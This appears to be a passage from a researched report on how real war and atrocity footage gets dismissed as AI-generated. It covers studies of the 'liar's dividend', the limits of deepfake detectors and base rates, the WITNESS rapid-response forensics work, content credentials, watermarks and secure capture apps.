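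The critics had good reason to distrust GHF, which ran a militarised aid operation outside the UN. Its later conduct gave them more. In the weeks after the video appeared, hundreds of people were killed near aid sites. GHF's head told the BBC that nobody had died near its own sites, then said he was not contesting that people had died. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that the footage was real but dishonestly framed, because it suggested that starving people welcomed the organisation. By calling the clip synthetic, the critics also dismissed evidence that could have helped their own case. The clip shows how the site's operators fenced the crowd in and where a contractor stood, which a lawyer investigating a shooting there would want to know.

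### Who accuses and who pays

Researchers at ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, read 1,200 posts that mentioned both the Gaza conflict and AI to see how often people dismissed material as AI-generated. The posts were from October and November 2023 and from August and September 2024. ISD's *How The Specter of AI Has Distracted from The Reality* (2024) reports that in the October sample, 62% of posts about a specific authentic image or video falsely called it AI-generated. About a quarter of all the posts claimed that most or all of one side's material was AI-generated, often based on a single example.

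The accusations came from both sides. One user dismissed real footage of casualties in the Nuseirat refugee camp as probably AI, and others repeated a Hamas representative's claim that images of its fighters' crimes on 7 October were "probably AI". The 62% figure means that when people argued about whether a real picture was AI, the wrong answer was more common than the right one. It does not mean that most people who saw real footage thought it was fake, because ISD collected only posts that already mentioned AI.

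Anyone can make the accusation, but it mostly harms people with little power. GHF had a spokesperson and a famous expert who took an interest in its video, while Ismail spent hours proving that he was alive. A human rights defender from Tigray, whom Alimardani and Rigot call Almaz, said that opponents edited pictures and videos to discredit her while a communications blackout made it hard to gather better evidence. The doubt can also put people in physical danger. During the Israeli attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed that their government was inventing civilian deaths and did not believe the strikes were dangerous until they saw the results themselves. Many also distrusted Israel's warnings to evacuate, and AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside the official ones.

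### Persuading the public and persuading a court

All these accusations were aimed at the public, and there are reasons to think they would not work the same way on judges. On X, nobody presides over the argument and an accuser loses nothing by being wrong. In court, the other side can demand reasons, call an expert and ask for the original file. A trial may also begin years after the event, by which time a doubt that lasted three days in March 2026 would be long gone.

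A defence lawyer has an easier task than a propagandist in one respect, because the defence needs only to raise a reasonable doubt about a video on which the case depends, not prove that it is fake. Delay can also help the defence. If the person who filmed has died and the platform has deleted the post, nobody can carry out the checks that would have resolved the doubt in the first week.

Public disbelief can also prevent a case from reaching court. Governments decide whether to fund an investigation or refer a situation to the ICC, and they may do less if voters think reports of dead children are made up. A witness whom thousands of strangers have called a fake may not want to testify. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

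So far, real evidence has rarely been dismissed as fake in court. Defendants and companies in American cases have suggested that real recordings might be deepfakes, as a later section describes. But when Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht wrote *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, before June 2025, they had seen no such argument in proceedings over mass atrocities, though they expected it to become popular.

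### What researchers have measured

In the first study of deepfakes in a real war, *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023), Twomey, Ching and colleagues collected 4,869 tweets from 1 January to 1 August 2022 that contained the word "deepfake" with "Zelensky", "Putin" or "Ukraine". They left out retweets and kept tweets in English, German and French, then read the tweets and sorted them by theme.

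Much of the misinformation the researchers found came from people who called real media deepfakes. Some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. In Gizmodo's *Wartime Deepfakes Really Are Blurring Reality, First Major Study Finds*, Twomey said that people used "deepfake" as "a buzzword to attack people online".

The study is good evidence that people dismiss real evidence as fake, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Its search missed tweets that called a video "staged" or just "fake". The researchers also excluded tweets in Russian and Ukrainian, partly to avoid exposure to combat footage, so the people closest to the war are largely missing. The tweets also don't show how many readers changed their minds.

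*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with a total of 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each main party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some read about it and others watched the video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The researchers wrote two versions of this claim, one stressing that nobody can tell what is true any more and the other blaming political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

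The table shows the change in support compared with silence. The changes are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| The politician's false claim | Scandal reported in text | Scandal shown on video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.17 | No clear effect in either experiment |
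| Opponents are behind it | +0.21 | No clear effect in February 2021; +0.14 in November 2022 |

When the scandal was reported in text, a single false claim of misinformation substantially increased support for the politician. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. The claims also worked on members of the opposing party. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician had really said the words. 44% of people believed it when they saw no reply, compared with about 36% when they read such a claim, though less precise questions in the earlier experiments had found no clear change in belief.

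Such claims were much less effective against video, but Schiff and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The politician called the text story false but called the video a deepfake, which is a more specific and perhaps less plausible claim. The data are also old, as the last experiments took place in November 2022, before ordinary people could generate realistic video from a sentence. By then, 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021, and one of the claims worked against video for the first time. The researchers could not tell whether greater awareness was the reason, because the experiment also came just after an election, when partisan feeling was high.

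The remaining experiment, which is less well known but matters more for the theory, compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim of misinformation beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat the plain denial by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. If falsely claiming misinformation works no better than saying "I didn't do it", deepfakes have given liars very little that they lacked before. But the researchers also raise the possibility that plain denials work better now too, because people have become more suspicious in general. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

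The TRUE project at Swansea University has come closest to testing evidence of an atrocity. In September 2023 its researchers recorded a mock criminal trial about an airstrike in Yemen, with the former ICC judge Sir Howard Morrison presiding, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes*. The trial used a real video with a fictional defendant and charges. Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors’ trust* says the video apparently shows a second strike landing while rescuers were pulling an injured person from rubble. Bellingcat had verified the video, which had been posted on Twitter. The defence argued that jurors should be wary of a video whose maker nobody could identify or question.

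Mock jurors watched the recorded trial, and the researchers analysed transcripts of their deliberations. Jenkins and colleagues report that the juries generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert who had explained it. The jurors spent more time on whether the evidence was strong enough to convict than on deepfakes, and they were uneasy that the person who filmed the video could not testify.

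Those jurors' concerns were roughly the ones the defence had raised, so the exercise provides little evidence of how they would have responded to a lawyer who argued at length that AI had made the video. It also took place before the best-known wartime fakes of 2025 and 2026, and international courts use professional judges instead of juries. Still, it suggests that a good expert can keep general anxiety about AI from influencing a jury's deliberations.

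### From politicians to atrocities

Schiff and colleagues' results do not apply directly to a massacre. Their participants judged American politicians accused of making embarrassing remarks, and the politicians themselves made the denials. At Minab, the people who called the evidence fake had no official role in the strike, and the states involved could have benefited without saying anything.

Atrocity footage may be easier to dismiss than a recording of a politician's gaffe, because viewers have usually never heard of the street, the victim or the person who filmed, and often have a strong loyalty to one side. But a large atrocity also leaves other evidence, such as bodies, survivors, satellite images and footage from other phones, while a politician's remark may exist on only one recording. Dismissal is therefore likely to do the most damage when a single clip is almost the only evidence,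 as with many of the killings in Iran in January 2026.

It is also unclear how much of the damage AI causes. The Minab accusation with more than 600,000 views was that the picture was old and came from Indonesia, which someone could have said twenty years ago. An accusation that a picture is AI-generated differs mainly in how hard it is to refute. A map was enough to disprove the Indonesia claim because it included a place and a time, but a person who says "AI" gives no details that anyone can check. Matching the background to a real cemetery helps, but an accuser can always reply that AI added the graves, and since the Russian flag videos that reply is no longer absurd.

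People on every side often call real atrocity footage fake. Such false claims can protect a politician's reputation against a written report. There is much less evidence that they work against video, and none yet that they have changed the result of an atrocity trial.

### Whether warnings make it worse

If Chesney and Citron are right, every article about deepfakes, even an accurate one, helps liars a little. Some experimental evidence supports this. Twomey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training improved people's ability to identify deepfakes but reduced their ability to recognise real media by 9%. The TRUE researchers told participants how well they had distinguished deepfakes from real videos, hoping to reduce their overconfidence. The participants' accuracy did not improve, and their confidence did not match it any better, but they became more inclined than a comparison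 group to think that later videos were deepfakes.

A small increase in suspicion can do a lot of harm when most material is real. If an archive holds 1,000 videos, 50 of them fake, and a warning leads viewers to reject 9 more of every 100 real ones, they will wrongly discard about 85 more real videos. Even if the warning also helped them catch every fake, they would make more mistakes than before. Arson gave Gizmodo a similar explanation for possibly misjudging Ismail, saying that people who spend their time online among images that are half synthetic start to assume that half of everything is synthetic. Still, accepting a fake can be a more serious mistake than rejecting a real video, because one fake could help convict an innocent person. A court might reasonably accept losing several real videos to prevent that.

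Not warning people about deepfakes also has risks. Before the invasion of 2022, the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might release a deepfake of President Zelensky surrendering. In March, hackers put such a video on a Ukrainian news website, and Zelensky quickly debunked it. The fake was poor, so it is hard to say how much the warning helped, but few people would argue that the government should have kept quiet.

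Twomey and colleagues recommend that journalists and officials be more careful about what they call a deepfake. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each took a video call from someone who appeared to be the mayor of Kyiv, and news outlets reported that a deepfake had fooled them. Two Russian pranksters later claimed responsibility without saying how they had done it. The researchers think the pranksters more likely reused clips from a real interview, perhaps with altered lip movements. The news reports had probably mistaken an older technique for AI, and made it a little easier to dismiss real videos as fake.

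## What detection tools can and cannot show

When someone calls a video fake, people often run it through a detector, software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made or altered it. Detectors are quick, many are free, and they work on files whose history is unknown. But they are wrong often enough to mislead anyone who takes the result at face value.

### From training examples to a label

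To build a typical detector, developers collect thousands of real and AI-generated clips and label each one. A model gives each clip a score between 0 and 1. If a fake gets a low score, the training software adjusts the model slightly to raise the score, and it does the reverse for real clips. After many rounds, most fakes in the training set get high scores and most real clips get low ones.

Detectors differ in the traces they measure, as Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, explain. Some measure faint patterns that generators leave in the fine detail of a picture. Others compare each frame's general visual features with those of known fakes, or measure how the picture changes between frames, because generated motion can be subtly irregular. Some newer detectors use a vision-language model, a chatbot-style model that accepts images, to judge whether the scene makes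 sense. (Reading a watermark is a different method, which the next section covers.)

The software turns the score into a label by comparing it with a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose the clip of soldiers shooting a kneeling man scores 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5 the software labels it fake, and with 0.7 it labels it real. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips. Developers' default thresholds vary widely. In Liu and colleagues' test, a detector called FIRE labelled every video fake, including the real ones, while another called RINE accepted 99.9% of the real videos but caught only 0.4% of the fakes.

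A single accuracy figure can be misleading. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 image detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. A program that answered "fake" every time would have been 79% accurate. It is more useful to know the share of fakes a detector catches and the share of real items it wrongly flags, called the false-positive rate. Researchers also report the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 100% means every fake scores higher than every real item, and 50% is no better than chance.

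### Why war footage is hard

A detector learns the traces of the generators in its training set, and a new generator may leave different ones. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and gave the first frame of each to video generators, which generated the rest of the video. Seven detectors that had achieved AUCs of 68% to 99% in earlier tests on other material averaged between 44% and 57% on the crisis videos, depending on the generator.

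Detectors can also learn shortcuts that have nothing to do with how a fake looks. Skyra, a detector based on a vision-language model, had a balanced accuracy of 72% to 75% on a set of especially deceptive videos. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of fake and real clips labelled correctly, so guessing gives 50%. Skyra's standard instructions include a timestamp for each frame. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers, balanced accuracy fell to 54%, so most of Skyra's advantage over guessing had come from the timestamps.

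Compression removes many of the traces that detectors rely on. When a platform re-encodes a video, the encoder discards faint detail that viewers hardly notice, which is where many generators leave their patterns. The AUC of WaveRep, one of the best detectors in Liu and colleagues' test, fell from 93% before compression to close to 50% after five rounds of simulated reposting. The clip of the kneeling man may already have been through several rounds by the time an analyst finds it.

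Real footage can also resemble a fake. Phone cameras repeatedly refocus, make fast-moving objects look bent and produce grainy pictures in the dark. D3, a detector that measures changes between frames, wrongly flagged real videos with such effects at a rate 39 percentage points higher than ordinary real videos. Detectors that analyze the content of a scene missed more fakes when the subject was war, crime or disaster, probably because people expect genuine footage of such events to be chaotic and blurred.

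Many detectors work mainly on faces, so they are little help with a video of an explosion at night. Audio detectors perform worse on languages missing from their training data. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) gives Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic as examples.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) summarises three weaknesses in using detector results as evidence, identified by Anne Hausknecht, who co-wrote the study of ICC judges. The training data may be poor or unrepresentative, there is no agreed threshold for calling something fake, and results become less certain when the material is unfamiliar. Even a much better detector would need an agreed threshold, because without one, two laboratories could get the same score for a video and give a court opposite labels.

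### Recent results

Detectors often do best on older collections of fakes. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) describes detectors that scored 99.6% on one such collection and did far worse on clips from TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. Similarly, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites results from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024.

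| Test | Material and detectors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, cited in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* | Deepfakes from social media; open-source and commercial detectors | Open-source detectors lost about half their AUC; no commercial system reached 90% accuracy |
| Liang and colleagues, August 2026 | Crisis videos from nine generators; seven conventional detectors | Caught 2.8% to 7.5% of fakes on average, at a 5% false-positive rate |
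| Liang and colleagues, August 2026 | The same videos; general-purpose chatbot models | The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy of about 63% |
| Liang and colleagues, August 2026 | A smaller set, re-encoded, shrunk, cut to 8 frames a second and given a news badge; specialised vision-language detectors | Caught 1.4% of fakes on average, down from 46% before these changes |
| Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | 10,000 videos after 1 to 20 rounds of simulated reposting; 18 detectors with public code | The best caught 14% of fakes, at a 1% false-positive rate |

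These tests are harsh, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues included a commercial detection service. Deshmukh and colleagues tested five, which typically outperformed chatbots and open-source detectors. But their test had only 21 real images, so misclassifying one of them changes a detector's false-positive rate by almost five percentage points. That is too imprecise to show whether a service is safe to use on an archive of mostly real images.

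People are not much better at spotting fakes by eye. Liu and colleagues asked 212 students and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips. Participants were correct about 55% of the time, and the specialists did no better than the students. In Liang and colleagues' study, reviewers identified generated videos 60% of the time, but only 41% of the time when the videos came from one generator, Seedance 2.0. They also mistook real crisis footage for generated video 23% of the time.

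### Why a flagged clip may still be real

Even a detector much better than these can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips. It would flag 45 fake clips and 95 real ones, so only 32% of the flagged clips would be fake.

If half the clips are fake, the same detector gives a very different result:

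| | 50 of 1,000 clips are fake | 500 of 1,000 clips are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 45 | 450 |
| Real clips flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Share of flagged clips that are fake | 32% | 90% |
| Fakes among the clips not flagged | 5 of 860 | 50 of 500 |

The detector itself has not changed. In the first archive there are 19 real clips for every fake, so a small error rate on real clips produces more flags than a high success rate on fakes. The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is

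$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + w\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of clips that are fake, $c$ is the share of fakes the detector catches and $w$ is the share of real clips it wrongly flags.

Investigators rarely know what share of the clips they examine are fake. They can estimate it from clips they have already checked, but the share may differ greatly between footage from a trusted witness and footage from an anonymous account. They therefore cannot work out how likely a flagged clip is to be fake from a detector's advertised accuracy alone.

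The problem is worse with the figures from Liu and colleagues' test. At its default threshold, D3 caught 74% of fakes and wrongly flagged 44% of real videos. In the archive with 50 fakes, it would flag about 454 clips, 37 of them fake. WaveRep, whose default threshold is much stricter, would flag about 11 clips, 6 of them fake, and miss the other 44 fakes.

### The prime minister in the coffee shop

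On 12 March 2026, during the Iran war, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a press conference by video. In one blurry frame he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, and people took this as proof that he was dead and that Israel was using AI to hide his death. Three days later he posted a video from the Sataf café in Jerusalem, where he ordered coffee and held up both hands to the camera.

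One detection tool scored the café video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while others gave the opposite result, according to Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* (2026). A post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* gave the figure as 78.9%. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Hany Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound, and that two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

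The 96.9% score means that the video had about a 3% chance of being real only if someone has checked, on similar footage with a similar proportion of fakes, that about 97 of every 100 clips with that score are fake. Without such a check, it shows only that the video scored close to the top of that tool's scale. Most people would still take it to mean a 3% chance, but Dashti warns against treating detector scores as probabilities of this kind.

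Some of the best evidence that the video was real came from elsewhere. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in Netanyahu's video to footage of the interior that a design studio had posted the previous September.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

The Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the café video to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers can send the Force a suspicious file, and WITNESS passes it to media forensics specialists. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, describes how three teams examined the video with tools that check for face swaps and analyze lip movements, motion and pixel patterns.

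Some of the tools flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup. The experts attributed them to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and thought the phone's portrait mode had probably blurred the background. None of the three teams found significant evidence of AI manipulation. The Force concluded that the video was very likely authentic, but many people online still refused to believe it.

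The Force has also helped expose fakes. It supported the finding that the video of a precise Israeli strike on Evin prison was probably AI-generated. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the video included still images of the prison gates from a 2021 article.

In Georgia, the Force examined a video used as evidence in a legal case against protesters. A detector had flagged it as AI, but the experts found that some blurring and a red circle added to highlight part of the scene had caused this. If the protesters' lawyers had relied on the detector alone, they might have accused the other side of fabricating the video when the edits were ordinary and visible.

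The experts could not settle some cases either. A video appeared to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine, but its resolution was too low for a conclusive result. They also could not reach a decision on a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures, because the recording was heavily compressed and had music in the background. Even when experts establish that AI did not make a recording, they may not know who is speaking, because the voice could be a human impersonator's. They can compare it with authentic samples, but they may not have any for a little-known militia officer.

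*Israel-Iran-US Conflict* (Chandra, 2026) reports that Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told a webinar that the Force had seen contradictory analyses from different specialists and false positives from its own tools. In one case, some experts chose not to watch extremely graphic footage and relied on the tools alone. The tools agreed, but detectors trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

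According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, some of the most advanced tools failed to give a reliable result in 36% of cases during the Force's first two years. In 33% of cases, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts. These figures do not apply directly to atrocity footage, because 64% of the cases were audio recordings and only 31% were videos, and because people presumably send the Force their harder cases.

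WITNESS used this experience to write the TRIED benchmark, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. It is a set of six criteria for judging a detector, not a test with a score:

- **Real-world performance:** the tool works on compressed, noisy and low-quality files.
- **Transparency:** it explains its results and limitations, beyond a label or a confidence score.
- **Accessibility:** its intended users can afford it, understand it and run it on the connection they have.
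- **Fairness:** its training data represent different languages, places and groups of people.
- **Durability:** its developers keep testing and updating it as generators change.
- **Integration:** it fits into a wider process of verification.

TRIED's fairness criterion came partly from a case involving a video of a former president of Ghana. The experts in that case warned that compression combined with darker skin could make detectors inaccurate. TRIED does not set a minimum accuracy for tools used on evidence. WITNESS asks standards bodies to set minimum requirements.

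### Chatbots and imitation forensics

Most people cannot consult three teams of experts, so many ask a chatbot. Grok and Google's Gemini both misidentified the authentic photograph of the graves at Minab as a picture of a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake* reports that Grok placed the Gaza photographs shared by Senator Sanders in Yemen in 2016. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* describes how, after a similar answer, users accused the French newspaper *Libération* of manipulation for publishing a genuine picture.

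Grok also repeatedly told users in June 2025 that an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv appeared to be real, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). It based its answers on credible news outlets' reports about the conflict, which were accurate but did not show that the video was genuine.

A chatbot can produce a confident answer from a picture's general appearance and related text without finding an earlier copy or running a forensic test. Its answer may also change. Chandra reports that Grok gave three origins for one video within 24 hours: Pakistan in 2014, Kabul in 2021 and Iran in 2026. Newer models with better search tools may make fewer of these mistakes, but an investigator would still need to check the sources.

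Some people use what looks like forensic analysis to discredit real pictures. On 1 March 2026 the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. An X user posted coloured "heatmaps" of his pictures, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and claimed that the pictures were very likely AI-generated. A specialist consulted for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) thought that AI had made the heatmaps. A second photographer had captured the same scene from another position seconds after Kouchari.

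A week later, an account that called itself a research institute attacked a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran. It used error level analysis, a real technique for finding differences in compression across an image. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file, and screenshots add their own compression. The thread had more than 600,000 views.

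### Fair uses of a score

Dashti suggests a few limited uses for detectors, including sorting files. With the good detector in the first archive, an analyst could examine 140 clips instead of 1,000 and still find 45 of the 50 fakes. The benefit is smaller with D3's results from Liu and colleagues' test. An analyst would have to examine 454 clips to find 37 fakes, while picking 454 clips at random would turn up about 23. In either case, the analyst should keep every clip and treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, because most flagged clips are real.

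A detector can also help an analyst decide which part of a file to examine. If it marks two seconds of a drone video showing a soldier with a flag, the analyst can check those frames for an inconsistent shadow or a jump in the flag's movement. Other analysts can examine such a fault and dispute it, which they cannot do with only the detector's score.

Finally, a score can inform an expert's opinion, provided the expert knows which version of the tool processed which copy of the file, what threshold it used, and how often it makes mistakes on similar footage. Another expert should be able to repeat the test. A later section discusses how much weight judges should give the resulting opinion.

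A low score from an AI detector does not make a video good evidence. The detector may have missed a fake, and even a perfect detector would pass real footage that was staged or miscaptioned.

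## Recording where a file came from: hashes, credentials and watermarks

A detector estimates a file's history from its content. Investigators can be more certain if someone recorded that history as it happened. An archivist can compute a hash when collecting a clip, a camera can sign a clip when saving it, and the developer of an AI generator can put a hidden mark in everything the generator makes. Each record starts at a different point in the file's history and gives no information about what happened earlier.

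### Hashes

An archivist who downloads the clip of the kneeling man will probably compute its hash with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. If a prosecutor repeats the calculation years later and gets the same string, the file is the one the archivist saved. In *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC*, Quick compares the hash to a tamper-evident seal. He wants the court to give more weight to files that come with a hash and a log of the source device, the time of collection, the tools and the investigator.

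A hash is only useful if nobody can replace it. Someone with access to the whole archive could alter the clip and overwrite its hash with a new one. Quick therefore recommends chained logs, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. Anyone who changes one entry then has to change every later entry, which is hard if someone else holds a copy.

A different hash does not prove tampering. The stranger's public post and the woman's original show the same shooting, but their hashes differ because the platform re-encoded the video. A matching hash also does not prove that the clip was genuine when the archivist saved it.

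### Content credentials, step by step

Content credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits, and they can start in the camera. They follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The signer makes each signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate from a recognised authority shows who the public key belongs to.

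Suppose the woman's phone had supported content credentials. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes the steps in its version 2.3 of December 2025, which version 2.4 followed in April 2026:

1. The phone writes a set of statements called assertions. They might give the phone model, the time and the fact that a camera captured the video. One of them must contain a hash of the video.
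2. The phone lists the assertions in a "claim", with a hash of each.
3. It signs the claim with the private key.
4. If it is online, it can also get a time-stamp, which is a signed statement of the time from an independent authority.
5. It packs everything into a "manifest" and embeds this in the video file.

If an analyst later blurs a bystander's face with an editing program that supports the standard, the program keeps the first manifest in the file and adds a second, which lists the edits and contains a new hash. The first manifest's hash will not match the blurred video, so the program checks that manifest before the edit and records the result. C2PA acknowledges that someone who receives only the edited file cannot repeat this check, which is a good reason for an archive to keep the original.

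A program called a validator checks the file, starting with the newest manifest. It verifies the signature and looks for a chain of certificates leading back to a trusted authority. It checks any time-stamp and may also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the video. If the video's hash does not match, either someone changed the video or the manifest belongs to a different file, and the validator cannot determine which.

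If all the checks succeed, a recognised device or program signed the file and its protected contents have not changed since. However, C2PA attributes to the signer only the assertions that the signer created, not those that the software gathered. A lawyer who wants to rely on a recorded location should check which group it is in.

### Faults in the standard

The US Department of Defense's guidance, *Content Credentials*, encourages the use of these credentials to prevent further erosion of trust in media. But Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the security of versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and concluded that nobody should rely on the credentials yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. They trust the underlying cryptography, but think the standard and the products based on it apply that cryptography badly.

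Some of the faults affect facts that could decide a war crimes case. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts location data in a part of the file that the hash does not cover, which lets people remove it later for privacy. The researchers changed the location in a signed photograph, and the validator ProofMode Verify did not detect the change and displayed the false location. C2PA lists this validator as conforming to its standard, but that certification is based largely on what companies report about their own products.

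Someone can also replace a time-stamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Validators then display the new date without warning that it may not be the original. Even a genuine time-stamp proves only that the file existed by that time, and the camera may have recorded it much earlier.

The most worrying example is an AI image with a real camera's signature. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign such an image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked the signature, an Adobe validator marked it valid and another marked it invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The standard makes online revocation checks optional because a query can reveal which file someone is examining, which a prosecutor with secret footage might well want to avoid.

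Google adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of its specification, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. A court can work around several of these faults by having an expert ask Nikon about a certificate, compare the stated location with landmarks in the picture and run more than one validator. A reader who sees only a tick beside a photograph is unlikely to make these checks.

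### Watermarks

Here, a watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator adds to its output. Some laws require developers to mark AI output, as a later section explains.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, compare several published methods. In one of these, Stable Signature, the developer adjusts the last stage of an image generator so that every picture it produces contains the same hidden message, 48 bits long in their test. To check a picture for the message, software extracts 48 bits and counts how many match. An ordinary photograph should match about 24 by chance. If each bit were a coin toss, 40 or more would match in only about one photograph in 600,000.

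Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Tree-Ring hides a circular pattern in that noise. Detection software runs the process backwards to estimate the original noise, then looks for the pattern. Gaussian Shading also marks the starting noise.

Recompressing or cropping a picture weakens these signals. A forger can go further by adding noise to the picture and having a second model redraw it. The result looks much the same, but the model has replaced the fine detail that held the mark.

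The table shows the share of AI-generated items that each method still identified after such changes, with thresholds set to flag one natural item in 1,000 by mistake.

| Method | Unchanged | Recompressed and cropped, or re-encoded | Redrawn by another model | Attacked to remove the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content credentials | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Signature | 97.8% | 64.3% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
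| Tree-Ring | 97.3% | 71.8% | 52.3% | 8.9% |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.3% | 86.2% | 67.1% | 24.3% |

The exact percentages are doubtful. The two researchers, both law students, say they used public copies of the video models Sora and Veo 2, but OpenAI and Google offered these only as online services. Tree-Ring needs access to a model's starting noise, so it is unclear how they could have applied it to either model. The general pattern is more credible because they cite earlier attacks by other researchers that reduced detection rates to below 50%.

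The zeros for content credentials are unsurprising, because re-encoding discards the manifest. C2PA tries to solve this with "durable" credentials. With these, a validator uses an invisible watermark, or a fingerprint computed from the picture, to find a copy of the lost manifest in an online repository.

Finding a generator's watermark is good evidence that AI was involved. A watermark helped expose the *Tehran Times* satellite image, for example. The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a file is genuine, since a forger may have removed it or used a generator that adds none. A watermark can also lead people to dismiss a real event if someone has sharpened a genuine photograph with an AI tool that marks its output.

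### Secure capture apps

A witness with an ordinary phone can install an app that records some of the same information. The eyeWitness to Atrocities app embeds the date, time and location in footage and stores it on a secure server to create a chain of custody, as Bienfait, who works for the project, explains in *Lessons from and for Syria*. Once the footage is on the server, a copy survives even if a soldier takes the phone.

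ProofMode, made by the developers' collective Guardian Project, adds a hash, a signature and data about the time, place and device to a photograph or video. The files stay on the phone until the user shares them. Tella, made by the non-profit Horizontal, encrypts what the user records, can look like another app such as a calculator, and lets the user delete files quickly. These features could protect someone at a checkpoint like those in Iran, where guards searched phones for protest footage, though a thorough search might still reveal the app.

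Footage from eyeWitness was used in at least one successful prosecution. On 21 September 2018, a military court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two militia leaders of murder and torture as crimes against humanity and sentenced them to life in prison. According to *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, no Congolese court trying mass crimes had seen audiovisual evidence before. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* describes how the group trained lawyers in the case to film evidence. In July 2017, one of them recorded mass graves in the villages the militia had attacked. The court saw an extract, and the material had to pass a check for tampering.

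Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) calls the app footage central to the convictions, but the law firm had worked on the app from the beginning and had an interest in its success. The app's data could help show where and when the lawyer filmed the graves, but the lawyer had not filmed the killings, so the judges needed other evidence of who had committed them.

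The organisation behind an app also decides what to pass on. One ICC judge gave McDermott and colleagues the hypothetical example of such an organisation receiving 15,000 videos and sending the prosecutor 1,000. The defence would want to see the other 14,000, which might help the accused, but the prosecutor would not have them.

### False scenes and endangered witnesses

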